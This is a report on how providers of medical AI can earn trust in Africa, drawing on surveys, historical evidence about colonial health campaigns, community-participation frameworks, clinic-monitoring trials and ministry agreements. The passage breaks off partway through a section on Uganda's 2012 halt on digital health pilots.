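# Earning trust in medical AI by working with communities, health ministries and clinicians

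## What trust in medical AI means and why people withhold it

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from data and uses them in patient care. Some of it reads X-rays, some advises clinicians during consultations, and a growing share answers patients directly through chatbots. The companies, charities and research groups that provide these tools get much the same advice everywhere about earning trust: involve local people, plan to stay, make commitments in public, look after data, and teach people what the tool can and cannot do. This advice carries particular weight in research on health AI in Africa, partly because so much of the technology comes from abroad and partly because foreign medicine has a bad record in some parts of the continent.

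Trust is the willingness to rely on a tool, a person or an institution when doing so carries a risk of harm. A patient who trusts a program to read her scan, for example, accepts that it may miss a tumour. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance through competence, honesty and concern for the people affected. People can trust a tool that does not deserve it and refuse to trust one that does, so making a product trustworthy does not by itself earn a provider people's trust. Researchers often use the term without defining it. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of public views published between 2022 and 2024 and found that only 20 defined trust.

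### How much trust, and in what

Calibrated trust means relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong, so it can require less trust as well as more. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025) asked people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa to imagine having three days of fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting, then showed them a real chatbot's reply to that complaint. The reply advised seeing a doctor as soon as possible and listed possible causes, from flu and food poisoning to autoimmune disease and cancer. The list omitted malaria, which is among the first things a nurse would test for in much of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A second version, in which the patient lived in a village in the respondent's own country, had the same list. Of the respondents, 61% judged the original reply fully accurate, and 79% thought the right diagnosis was among the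 suggestions. Someone with malaria who believed that, and stayed at home with the rest, fluids and ibuprofen that the reply also recommended, would have trusted the chatbot too much, and a campaign to raise trust in it would have made that mistake more likely.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) argues that health systems should aim for people to rely on a tool in proportion to what it has been shown to do, and treats higher trust ratings as an incomplete sign of success. A rating does not show whether people trusted the tool when they should have.

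A patient whose clinic uses an AI tool may trust the tool, the organization that provides it, the clinician who reads its output or the ministry that approved it without trusting the others. For example, a mother may follow a nurse's advice without caring what software the nurse consulted. A man may find a chatbot's answers sound but still suspect the company of selling his questions, and more evidence of the chatbot's accuracy would not address that suspicion.

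Most research has examined trust in the tool itself. Of the 41 studies in the review, 28 dealt with trust in algorithms and 7 with trust in software such as chatbots, while 4 dealt with trust in the people involved and 3 with trust in organisations. This is lopsided, because people often judge a technology by the people associated with it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of 14 academics, cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens's argument that patients come to trust a health system through its "flesh-and-blood" representatives, such as doctors. If Giddens was right, patients' trust in a new tool depends largely on their trust in the clinic's staff, and the tool can also reduce that trust.

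### What the experts in Nteasee blamed

*Nteasee*, whose title means "to understand" in Akan Twi, a language of Ghana, combined long interviews with experts and a survey of the public. Fieldwork ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Asiedu and colleagues advertised for interviewees through their own networks, AI community groups and social media, and chose 50 people from 17 countries out of 445 volunteers. Twelve were medical doctors, twelve worked on AI, seven worked in public health and the rest worked in other parts of digital health. Most lived in Africa, and the others belonged to the African diaspora or had worked on the continent for more than ten years. Each spoke to one interviewer by video for 90 to 120 minutes about health equity, historical bias, colonialism and AI. The researchers coded the transcripts without a fixed list of themes and discussed the codes until they agreed.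 Trust was one of the five main themes they found.

The experts traced mistrust more to history than to the software. A doctor in Nigeria described widespread scepticism towards whatever seems to come from the Global North (the richer industrial countries) and a habit of asking what the newcomers are hiding. A public health researcher in Tanzania thought that AI could look like a continuation of colonialism, with outsiders again predicting and directing people's lives. Another Nigerian doctor said that people who remember colonial rule as pure exploitation will question the altruism of anyone who now offers a vaccine or an algorithm to improve their health.

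This suspicion can focus on data. One Kenyan doctor feared that countries that had once colonised Africa might introduce AI models to take people's information for research, with no one locally able to control how much the model processed. People outside Africa also worry about data. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, 87% of respondents had some or a lot of fear that AI would bring more data collection and mass surveillance, although 95% trusted physicians and 88% trusted technology. Fear about data can therefore be common even where general trust is high, and a provider probably cannot attribute all of it to memories of colonial rule.

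Several experts attributed mistrust of medical AI to misunderstanding. A machine learning researcher in South Africa said people were rejecting AI because they had wrong ideas of what it is and can do. There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Scholars of science and society call it the deficit model, the assumption that people mistrust a technology because they lack knowledge about it. Goisauf and colleagues summarise long-standing criticism of the model, including that one-way communication does not automatically raise trust and that technologies often carry risks their makers do not see at once. Asiedu and colleagues also count as misunderstanding some patients' wish to see a doctor face to face, which is a preference that more information will not correct.

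The last complaint was about responsibility. A community health worker in Kenya (a local person with short training who provides basic care and advice outside clinics) pointed out that when AI misdiagnoses someone there is "no human face to blame", and expected this to make people afraid of it. A public health researcher in Nigeria objected to talk of algorithms as if they had minds of their own, because it excuses the people who built them from incomplete data. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper, makes a similar point about clinical care, arguing that responsibility spreads over developers, regulators, hospitals and users until no one is clearly in charge. Unclear responsibility seems the easiest of the interview complaints to address, because a provider and a ministry can at least write down who is responsible for what. Experts also wanted to know what data a model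 had been trained on, and one Nigerian doctor asked developers who cannot remove a bias to at least disclose it.

### The remedies they proposed

The experts emphasized community involvement most. They wanted it to begin while developers were still deciding which problem to solve, so that people would have some ownership of the tool and not feel that outsiders had forced it on them. For example, one Kenyan doctor suggested going to a village, asking people how they would explain a fever and what it feels like, and having the tool learn their words for it.

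A public health researcher based in the United States said that trust in the provider matters more than anything else, and that a provider has to show health administrators and ministries that "you plan to stay". The Nigerian doctor who had described scepticism towards the North also wanted many pilot studies that demonstrate success. A provider could easily meet one of these demands and fail the other, for example by running a string of good pilots and leaving after each.

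The proposals for education included at least two that are in tension. A public health researcher in Kenya wanted people to hear how AI products work, along with their benefits and risks. The Kenyan community health worker wanted conferences, media and television adverts to tell the public about the advantages of health AI, backed by facts about its use elsewhere. Knowing the risks can help people rely on a tool at the right moments, but advertising its advantages raises trust whether or not the tool deserves it, which worsens calibration if the tool is poor.

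Finally, good data practices meant using data responsibly, settling who owns the data and sharing the benefit with the people it came from. The experts also listed good and bad practices for collecting data.

All of this is opinion, as no one in the study applied a remedy and measured trust before and after. Asiedu and colleagues describe views as common or widespread but do not count how many of the interviewed experts held each one. They also note that none of the 50 experts named AI safety or responsible AI as their field. The experts were mostly explaining other people's mistrust, and the study's survey only partly addressed what those people themselves think.

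### What the public answered

In November 2023, the survey company GutCheck ran a one-week online questionnaire with 672 respondents: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. Between 74 and 78% said they were likely or extremely likely to trust a health intervention, such as a diagnosis, if they learned that it used AI. About 72% thought AI was likely to be a force for health empowerment in their country, and 98% expected it to bring at least some benefit. Concern was also common, though milder than the experts' accounts would suggest. Although 89% had some concern about AI in health, only 47% were at least moderately concerned.

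The trust question was about a diagnosis performed "at least in part" with AI. This wording allows for a doctor's involvement, so respondents who said yes may have been trusting the doctor.

Their answers on colonialism complicate the experts' account more than the headline figures do. Two thirds (66%) thought AI was likely to empower high-income countries at Africa's expense, and 45% saw some connection between AI and colonialism. Since 74% would probably trust an AI-assisted diagnosis, at least 40% of the sample must have both expected high-income countries to gain at Africa's expense and been inclined to trust the diagnosis. Suspicion about who profits from AI evidently doesn't always lead people to refuse care that uses it, at least on a questionnaire. Their trust was also conditional. When asked about a tool that had proved less accurate for one group of people, only 33% would still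 use it, 35% said it would depend, and 31% would not use it at all.

The sample is too selective to support the conclusion that experts worry and ordinary Africans do not. GutCheck admitted only adults with at least a high-school diploma who said that they read complex technical English "very well" and had some familiarity with AI. Of those surveyed, 58% held a bachelor's degree, about 87% were under 40, and more than half had read a lot about AI and used it themselves. The people the experts described as mistrustful, such as villagers with little schooling and no English, could hardly have taken part. The margin of error of 3 to 4% accounts for random sampling error but not for their exclusion. Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction limits how far the results generalise, and call for in-person work in local languages.

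Google, which develops health AI, funded the study, and all the authors were its current or former employees. These ties don't justify dismissing the numbers, but they are a reason to want independent researchers to replicate them, particularly because the results are good news for Google.

No close repeat of the survey has appeared, and such surveys are rare in Africa. None of the 41 studies that Godinho Nascimento and colleagues reviewed took place in an African country. The best comparison is a larger survey from the same year. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is based on questionnaires collected from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Among the 728 patients in Africa, about 44% trusted AI much or very much to provide information about their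 health, and 42% trusted it that much for diagnosis. Both shares are close to those for the whole sample.

That looks far below 74%, but much of the gap may come from the scale. Patients could also choose "medium" trust, and a further 31% of the African group did so for diagnosis, which brings those with at least medium trust to 73%. Whether the survey appears to show that Africans trust health AI therefore depends on the cut-off. The spread of answers is more informative. African patients were more likely than the whole sample to choose "very little" trust in AI for diagnosis (8.3% against 4.4%), but also more likely to choose "very much" (13.9% against 10.2%). When asked how AI and physicians should share diagnosis, 69% of the African patients wanted the two to work together, with the physician making the final decision.

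The hospital survey has some of the same limitations. Its 26 languages included English, French and Portuguese but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, patients had to complete the form unaided, and 55% of the African respondents had a university degree. The survey did reach people who were seeking care, but like *Nteasee* it recorded what people say about AI in general, not how they decide whether to accept a test or follow advice.

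### Whether history causes mistrust

The experts' leading explanation is that colonial history makes people wary of foreign medicine. This is plausible but hard to test by asking people, who may cite history because it is a respectable reason, or feel its effects without knowing the events. In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) tested the explanation by studying people's behaviour. Their study is not about AI, but it is much stronger evidence about the cause than any interview.

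Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams toured villages in Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa (now the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon and the Republic of Congo) to fight sleeping sickness, a lethal disease spread by tsetse flies. They forced people, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included spinal taps. For years they injected people, including some not known to be ill, with an arsenic-based drug called atoxyl. Its effective dose was close to the lethal dose, and it partly or wholly blinded up to a fifth of patients. Later the teams injected whole villages with Lomidine as a preventive, though doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans. It sometimes caused gangrene and death, and it did not prevent the disease.

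Lowes and Montero digitised three decades of the teams' records and calculated the share of those years in which the teams visited each area. They matched the areas to modern household surveys in which fieldworkers offer a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV, and treated refusal as a sign of mistrust in medicine. Of roughly 71,000 people, 4.8% refused. After controlling for climate, disease, missions, the slave trade, education and wealth, 15 years of visits were associated with a 5.4-percentage-point increase in refusals, which is larger than the average refusal rate. Fifteen years of visits were also associated with a 5.8-point decrease in the share of recommended vaccinations that young children had completed, which averaged about 53%.

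This pattern could have arisen even if the campaigns had no effect, because the teams may have gone mostly to places that were already different. To address this, the economists looked for something that affected where teams went but did not itself affect attitudes to medicine. They chose how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. Women soaked cassava at riverbanks, where tsetse flies live, and because cassava yields more calories per acre, farmers cleared less of the bush that harbours the flies. Areas suited to cassava therefore had more sleeping sickness and received more visits. Using only the differences in visits that the soil predicts, Lowes and Montero estimated that 15 years of campaigns raised refusals by 8.2 points. Their standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 14. The matching estimate for vaccination, a fall of about 12.5 points, is much less certain, with a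 range from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 2.

The method fails if cassava soil affects refusals by some other route, such as diet or income. Cameroon offered a check because Britain governed a strip of the country and organised no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, cassava soil predicted refusals on the formerly French side but not on the British side. This supports the method but is not decisive, because the difference between the two sides is statistically significant for vaccination but falls just short of the usual threshold for blood tests (p = 0.057 with the full set of controls).

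People may refuse a finger prick for reasons other than mistrust, such as the slight pain or not wanting to learn the result. Lowes and Montero answer that the discomfort should be the same everywhere, and that the pattern holds even when only anaemia tests are counted, where the result is much less frightening. Access does not seem to explain it either. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in areas the campaigns visited often were as likely as others to have a health centre nearby, but more likely to have gone the past year without contact with one. The campaigns' effect was specific to medicine. These people trusted neighbours, police, courts and religious leaders as much as anyone else did. World Bank health projects earned lower ratings in the areas with more visits, but the Bank's other projects there did not.

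So the experts in *Nteasee* were right that history can cause mistrust, and that the mistrust can outlast the people who were harmed. But the cause in this case is narrower than colonialism. France and Britain both colonised Cameroon, and the effect appears where soldiers held people down for dangerous injections. Lowes and Montero studied none of the five countries in the *Nteasee* survey, so the 5.4 points should not be applied to Kenya or Ghana. A provider would do better to find out what earlier health campaigns, drug trials or data projects did in the district where it wants to work. The finding also counts against treating mistrust as ignorance. These families had learned something true about the medicine that came to their village, and explaining how a new tool works does not address what they learned. Even with this history, about 19 in 20 people across the sample agreed to the test.

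The study did not test ways to repair the damage. Lowes told the American Economic Association that health campaigns in such places need a lot of support from local leaders, and that identifying the right people is "probably really important".

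## Choosing whom to involve and how much say to give them

Community involvement means that the people a tool will affect help decide what to build, how to build it and whether to use it. The advice to involve the community leaves open which people to invite and how much they can change. A provider that doesn't decide this early will probably do what is convenient, inviting whoever the district office can gather at short notice and asking them to comment on a finished product.

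### Five levels of say

A common scale for deciding how much say to give people is the *Spectrum of Public Participation* (2022), from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Its five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each level comes with a promise to the public, and IAP2 treats these promises as the most important part of the scale. IAP2 considers any level legitimate, depending on the goals, time, resources and public concern in each case.

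Suppose a provider wants to bring tuberculosis screening to a rural district. A van will carry an X-ray machine from village to village. Software will score each chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, and anyone whose X-ray scores above a threshold will give a sputum sample for a laboratory to test.

If the provider only informs people, it promises to keep them up to date with balanced information. It might pay for leaflets, radio announcements in the local languages and a meeting where a nurse explains what a high score means. This costs little beyond translation, printing and airtime. People can't change anything about the project, though each person can still decide whether to turn up.

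Consulting means asking for opinions on a plan, through surveys, focus groups or public meetings. The provider promises to listen and to tell people how their views influenced the decision. Villagers might point out that the van is due on market day, when everyone is away, or that neighbours will assume anyone in the queue has tuberculosis. The provider could then change the day and move the queue out of sight. People can change details like these if the provider agrees. Consulting takes some weeks and requires interpreters, payments to participants and someone to write up the answers.

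At the "involve" level, the provider works with people throughout and promises that their concerns will be "directly reflected in the alternatives developed". The villagers would meet the team before a plan exists and again as it develops. They might ask for the van to offer blood pressure checks too, so that queuing doesn't reveal why someone has come. They can add options, but the provider still chooses among them. This takes months and needs managers who are free to change the plan, so a team whose contract already fixes the design can't honestly make this promise.

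In collaboration, residents help make the decision itself. The threshold for flagging someone is a good decision to share, because setting it involves judging which harm is worse. Suppose that among 10,000 people screened, 100 have tuberculosis. A low threshold flags 2,000 people and catches 90 of the cases, while a higher one flags 1,000 and catches 80. The low threshold finds ten more sick people but also sends 990 more healthy ones to give a sample and wait anxiously for the result. Residents are at least as well placed as engineers to weigh these harms. To share the decision with them, the provider needs a standing panel with training, written roles and a budget, and it has to accept slower decisions.

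When a provider empowers people, it promises to implement what they decide. Residents could refuse the van, or choose to spend the money on laboratory staff instead. The main drawback for the provider is that it may lose its project. A provider also can't hand over decisions that aren't its own to make. A ministry will usually keep the power to approve a medical device, and residents can't make inaccurate software accurate by voting for it. So a provider can more easily give residents the power to refuse a tool than the power to approve one.

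A project can move between levels. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) combines the five levels with five stages in the life of an AI tool: defining the problem, designing and testing, deploying, evaluating and improving. Any level can apply at any stage. For example, the provider of the van might inform people about radiation, collaborate with them on the threshold and let them decide whether the van returns for a second year. The scale is also being revised. Participants in a consultation summarised in IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* asked for stronger promises, a layout that looks less like a ladder, and a reconsideration of the words "consult" and "empower".

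### From the first list of names to the report back

The first step is to list the people the tool will affect. This list should be based on what the tool does, not on which organisations have offices nearby. The screening van affects the people it screens, those it wrongly flags, those it misses, those who live too far from its route and the laboratory technicians who receive the extra samples.

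Providers often skip this step and consult a convenient group instead of the wider public. The University of Cambridge's *Equitable, trustworthy and safe research in healthcare technology, data and artificial intelligence* describes two workshops held in 2024 to explore "the public's views". The 16 participants in Kampala were medical students, students of related health professions and specialist doctors. They discussed how Ugandans use phones, including people in remote areas without electricity, and estimated that around 90% of the population were in the lower tiers of phone access. Some came from rural regions, and they may well have been right. But the workshop had recruited through the membership of a partner organisation, InciSion Uganda, so it could not show what a farmer without a phone would want from a health service.

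The provider then needs to find people whom formal leaders don't represent. A village chairperson may represent settled families well but know little about seasonal labourers, recent migrants or people who hide their illness. Clinic staff can often pass an invitation to patients who have stopped tuberculosis treatment, for example, without giving the provider their names. The provider can also ask each person it meets who has been left out. In the Canadian project that Abejirinde and colleagues studied, participants suggested working through faith organisations and community health ambassadors, who have a similar role to community health workers.

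How people are invited greatly affects who takes part. For *Community perspectives on health AI*, Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026) held five online discussions in the US state of Michigan. They recruited the first group through a University of Michigan website for research volunteers and the other four through community partners, who used emails, texts, newspaper advertisements and fliers in places such as food pantries and libraries. In the first group, 30% had no bachelor's degree and 24% had household incomes below $50,000, compared with 74% and 69% in the second. The third group had as many graduates as the first, but 94% of its members were Middle Eastern or Arab American, compared with 5% of the first. Each partner reached the people it knew, so a provider probably needs several partners. Even so, 47% of all participants worked in healthcare, and the project excluded anyone who was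 not fluent in English or had no device for a video call.

Involvement should begin while the provider is still choosing the problem, as the experts in *Nteasee* urged. At the first meeting in the tuberculosis district, the provider would ask what happens to someone who has coughed for a month, without mentioning the van. If the answer is that the laboratory keeps running out of supplies, faster screening will only lengthen the wait for results. A provider that has already built its software has a strong reason to ignore that answer.

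Ryan and colleagues paid each participant $200 for a session of five and a half hours and two 20-minute surveys, or about $32 an hour. The Canadian project gave patients and community representatives a gift card worth 150 Canadian dollars and covered their transport. In a poor rural district, the payment should at least replace a day's earnings. Otherwise, most participants will be people who can spare the day, such as salaried officials. Critics and supporters should receive the same amount.

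During the meetings, someone needs to record what people asked for, who decided, what changed and, if nothing did, why not. One entry might read: "Residents asked us not to come during planting. The operations manager moved the visit from April to July." If the provider grants every request, that suggests nobody asked for anything difficult, and the record deserves as much suspicion as one in which the provider grants none.

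The last step is to report back to the same people. Ryan and colleagues mailed each participant a two-page account of the results, then invited them all to a 90-minute online meeting, which 69 of the 159 attended. Leaders and experts in AI also came to listen. For the van, reporting back would mean returning to the villages before the next round of screening and explaining aloud, in the local language, which requests the provider had refused.

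### Recognising tokenism

Tokenism is involving people for appearance's sake, when nothing they say can affect the outcome. For example, a provider might buy the van and sign a contract with the ministry before holding a village meeting with lunch and photographs. The IAP2 scale offers little protection against this, since the provider could still label that meeting "collaborate". Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out that the scale presents only constructive participation and leaves out insincere efforts and broken promises.

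IAP2's core values give a better test. State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation* lists them, including a promise that the public's contribution will influence the decision and a duty to tell participants how it did. An outsider can check both. The first meeting should have taken place before the contract was signed or the model was finished. The attendance list should include people who work for neither the provider nor the government. The record of requests should contain at least one change that was expensive or inconvenient for the provider. A few participants, asked privately, should be able to name something that is different because they came. If the provider fails most of these checks, it would have done better to hand out leaflets, because it would not have falsely promised people influence.

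### Two recent AI projects

The Canadian project, AI for Diabetes Prediction and Prevention, covers Peel, a region of Ontario where diabetes is common. Its researchers had already built two models that use routine health records to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes and who will suffer complications. They planned a dashboard to show health officials how risk varies across the population. In May 2024 they held a 90-minute workshop on how to involve the community in using the models.

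Thirty people attended. Six were patients or caregivers, two represented community organisations, three led public health services and four provided care. The other fifteen were twelve members of the project team and three representatives of its funder. Abejirinde and colleagues had drawn ten principles of community involvement from six earlier papers. Participants silently wrote down their own ideas, ranked the principles on their phones or laptops, discussed the result, and put up notes on how to apply each one.

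They ranked trust first. They said a project earns it by starting from existing relationships with people the community trusts, coming back repeatedly and keeping its commitments. They warned that a team that failed to follow through could lose any trust it had gained. Equity came second, which meant involving a diverse group of participants and offering more than one way to take part. For accountability, the third principle, they asked for regular reports, written roles and shared leadership. Transparency, the fourth, included admitting conflicts of interest and the tool's limits. Codesign, the fifth, meant continuing feedback on the design and decisions that people could reopen. The last was value alignment, which meant that developers should learn what the community cares about and show that the tool serves it.

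Four of the ten principles did not make this list. Participants agreed that other principles already covered two of them, education and early engagement. The other two, power-sharing and empowerment, would have given patients the most control. Only 15 attendees came from outside the team and its funder, so at least eight of the 23 people who took part in the ranking were insiders. The published ranking does not separate their votes from the patients', which makes it hard to tell who left out power-sharing and empowerment.

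Abejirinde and colleagues place the workshop at the "involve" and "collaborate" levels of the scale. That is fair for the list of principles, which the participants chose, but not for the models, because patients had no part in choosing the problem or building the software, as the researchers acknowledge. They plan to set up an advisory group of patients and community organisations for the next stages. Whether that group can change or stop officials' use of the models will matter more than the list of principles.

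The Michigan project used public deliberation, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. This suits medical AI because a survey of people who know little about it mostly collects first impressions. Ryan and colleagues prepared the material using two focus groups, 29 interviews and weekly meetings with community partners. They mailed a booklet to the 159 participants about two weeks ahead. On the day, participants heard two talks and split into groups of six to eight, each with a trained facilitator.

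Participants hoped that AI would bring quicker and more accurate diagnosis, shorter waits and less paperwork. They were uneasy about doctors using it without telling them, and about weak regulation, which one participant compared to the Wild West. Most of their requests concerned the institutions around the software: notice of when and why AI is used, testing and oversight, a clear statement of who is responsible for errors, and final decisions that stay with clinicians and patients. They also wanted people like themselves to help make the rules. Without that, one said, "I don't think we're going to trust it completely". The researchers drew these themes from a close reading of ten of the 25 small-group discussions, after which they found no major new ones.

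Participants discussed health AI in general, and no decision about a particular tool depended on the outcome. The exercise was well run, but on the IAP2 scale it is closest to consultation.

Neither project has shown that involvement changed anyone's trust. The Canadian workshop did not measure trust. In Michigan, Ryan and colleagues asked about trust before and after each session, but they published only the demographic answers and left the rest for a later paper. Even if trust rose, the reason would be unclear, because there was no comparison group and people who have just spent a pleasant, paid day with researchers may report more trust for a while. Participants also had no tool to rely on or reject.

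### Three trials in clinics without AI

The strongest evidence on the effects of involvement comes from community monitoring of ordinary clinics in Africa. Researchers survey households about their local clinic and turn the answers into a report card. Facilitators present it to villagers and clinic staff in separate meetings, and each group draws up a plan. The facilitators then bring the two groups together to agree on what each will do. Because the researchers choose at random which clinics take part, they can attribute later differences between the clinics to the programme.

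Björkman and Svensson ran the first of these trials in Uganda (*Power to the People*, 2009). Villagers put more pressure on clinics, more people used the clinics, and treatment improved. Infants weighed more and fewer children under five died. The results helped make community monitoring popular with aid agencies. This line of research covered 75 rural dispensaries, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

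Ten years after that trial began, a larger team tried to repeat the programme as closely as it could. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) compared clinics that received the full programme with clinics that received nothing, covering 187 health centres in 16 districts and 7,288 households. The other 189 of the study's 376 centres received only parts of the programme. On average, 100 people attended each community meeting, and 50 villagers and four staff members attended each joint meeting. Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

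After 20 months, Raffler and colleagues found no increase in villagers' monitoring of staff or use of the clinics, and no improvement in children's health or survival. The relationship between health workers and the community, the closest of their measures to trust, didn't change either. Treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08, both well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. There were small practical gains, such as a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the share of patients who said staff had explained their diagnosis clearly, and a fall of 5.9 points in shortages of key drugs.

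The third trial began in Sierra Leone in 2012, two years before Ebola arrived. It covered 254 government clinics, according to J-PAL's *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2021). Some clinics received community monitoring, and others a scheme that gave staff non-financial awards. The researchers found that during the epidemic these programmes increased the reporting of Ebola cases by 62% and significantly reduced deaths from the disease.

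The evidence best fitted the explanation that people had come to think better of their clinics before the outbreak, and so were readier to report symptoms and accept treatment. Christensen and colleagues also considered whether there was more Ebola near these clinics, or whether officials there had become better at finding cases. Reporting symptoms meant taking a serious risk, so this is trust in the full sense. But Christensen and colleagues report that the awards also improved people's opinion of the clinics, and rewarding staff does not give villagers a say. The 62% therefore can't be attributed to community involvement alone.

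Raffler and colleagues compared the trials, using national death rates among young children as a rough measure of health conditions at the start.

| Trial | Start | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure | More clinic use | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Björkman and Svensson, Uganda | 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christensen and colleagues, Sierra Leone | 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
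| Raffler and colleagues, Uganda | 2014 | 59 | No | No | Slightly | No |

The entry for treatment in Sierra Leone is debatable. Christensen and colleagues argue that because health improved under community monitoring, the care had probably improved somewhat.

### Why the results differ

Raffler and colleagues favour an explanation based on starting conditions. Where many children die and few sick people go to a clinic, a programme that gets more of them to go can save lives. Uganda's child death rate roughly halved between the two trials there, which left less to gain. In the later trial, child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been most common. A similar programme in Tanzania, where the death rate was also 59, had no effect on health.

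This fits the pattern but is far from proven. The evidence comes from a handful of countries, and most of the differences between better-off and worse-off areas within the Ugandan trial could be due to chance. Clinic use also still had room to grow. Among households in the later trial that had needed treatment in the previous year, only 45% had gone to a government health centre, while 32% had visited traditional healers or treated themselves.

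Another explanation is that villagers had no power to discipline anyone. Staff could blame poor care on missing drugs or late salaries, and villagers couldn't tell whether this was true. That may well explain why pressure failed to appear in 2014, but not why it had appeared in 2004 under the same president. Attendance doesn't explain the difference between the trials either. Fewer than 20% of households in the later trial's villages had heard of the meetings, but attendance in the first trial was equivalent to only about 6% of local households. Chance may have played a part too, since small trials give less precise estimates and can make an effect look larger than it is.

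The disappointing Ugandan trial is probably the better guide for a provider planning today. By 2020, child death rates in most African countries were closer to Uganda's in 2014 than to those in the two trials that reduced child deaths.

### What carries over to AI

All three programmes gave people information about an existing clinic and a chance to confront its staff. None let them help design a new technology or refuse it, so the trials can't show what fuller involvement in an AI tool would achieve. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong.

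If 100 residents meet to help plan the tuberculosis van, most people in the district will never hear about the meeting. They will judge the van by what happens when they visit it. Involving residents can still build these people's trust indirectly, by making the service better.

Residents also need access to someone with authority. In Uganda, the programme's effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. Officials chose whether to attend, so something else about those places may explain the difference. Still, a residents' panel that reports to a district health officer who can suspend the van has more leverage than one that can only complain to the provider.

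The blame problem is likely to be worse with AI. If the van misses a case, the fault may lie with the software, the X-ray operator, the threshold or the laboratory. Residents who see only the total number of cases found can't tell which, so the provider should publish figures for each stage.

Patients in Uganda were more satisfied although their health had not improved. Raffler and colleagues think better treatment by staff is the likely cause, but they say people may also have been pleased to have taken part, and cite other studies in which taking part raised satisfaction without any other tangible benefit. If that happens with an AI tool, involving people could increase their trust in it without making it more accurate. A provider therefore needs to show what involvement changed in the tool as well as how people felt about it.

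### Delay and capture by local elites

Critics object that involvement takes too long and that powerful people take it over, and both objections are often true. The Michigan team needed dozens of interviews and weekly meetings to prepare for discussions that settled nothing about any tool. In a district with tuberculosis, infectious people go untreated during each month of meetings.

The provider can limit the delay by involving people most deeply in the decisions that are hardest to reverse. It can consult quickly about where the van stops, begin work, and change the route after the first round. It should take longer over whether to bring the van at all, since a district that comes to depend on it may lose other services. Participants in Peel also suggested replacing separate efforts for each project with one permanent arrangement for the region, so that a trained panel would already be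 in place when a second AI tool arrived. Supporters of involvement argue that it also saves time by preventing providers from building the wrong thing. This is plausible, but neither AI project measured whether it does.

Capture by local leaders is harder to deal with. A provider often needs their help to reach a community, especially where past medical campaigns did harm, and they may then fill the meeting with relatives and allies. The Ugandan researchers partly addressed this by basing their report cards on a random sample of about 55 households per area, so nobody could hand-pick whose views were included. But they had checked the village lists used for sampling with the chairperson and other local figures, so a family missing from the lists could still have gone unheard. In Peel, silent writing and individual voting made it harder for confident speakers to dominate. A provider can also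 meet women, labourers or former patients separately, and publish how many people from each group took part. None of the trials tested whether such measures prevent capture.

Leaving the community out still leaves the decision to elites, because the provider, the funder and the ministry then make it, and they are further from the village than its chairperson is. Capture by local elites does become more dangerous as the community gets more say, since a captured panel with the final word decides for everyone, while a focus group can only give bad advice. Before handing over a decision, a provider should be able to show who sits on the panel, how they got there and which of the people the provider first listed are still missing.

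## Agreeing with health ministries on a service that will last

Residents can turn the tuberculosis van away, but the power to license its software and pay its nurses lies mostly with the health ministry and related agencies. A provider that has won a district's support therefore still needs an agreement with the state.

### What a ministry controls

A ministry, or a regulator that answers to it, decides whether clinics may use the van's software. It approves or refuses the use of patient data, which has itself become a source of disputes. It runs the national record systems, including the register where new tuberculosis cases must be recorded. It employs the nurses and laboratory technicians whose time the van will take up. Where there is public health insurance, the ministry or a state insurer also decides whether it covers the service.

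A provider needs a licence and permission to use data before it can start. Whether its service lasts depends more on records, staff and payment, which governments have often left unsettled. *Formalising remote consulting in primary care services for underserved populations* reports that in 2023 Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania and Uganda all had national policies on digital health and telemedicine. But none had guidelines on how to deliver remote consultations or included them in health workers' official scope of practice. None had a mechanism to pay for them either, so a telemedicine company could have had the government's support and still had no one to bill.

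Ministries also have reason to be wary of short pilots. A pilot takes nurses away from clinic work, trains them on a new app and collects data on its own server. When the grant ends, the nurses have lost the time they spent on it, nobody maintains the server, and patients who relied on the service lose it. People in the field call the build-up of such projects "pilotitis".

### Uganda's halt on new pilots

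In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry halted new digital health projects unless they went through a special approval process. Zere, writing for the Ugandan rights group CEHURD, says the halt was to last until the ministry had drawn up comprehensive guidelines. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that the ministry wanted future projects to be interoperable (able to exchange data with other systems) and sustainable, and to follow its data requirements and the country's cyber laws.

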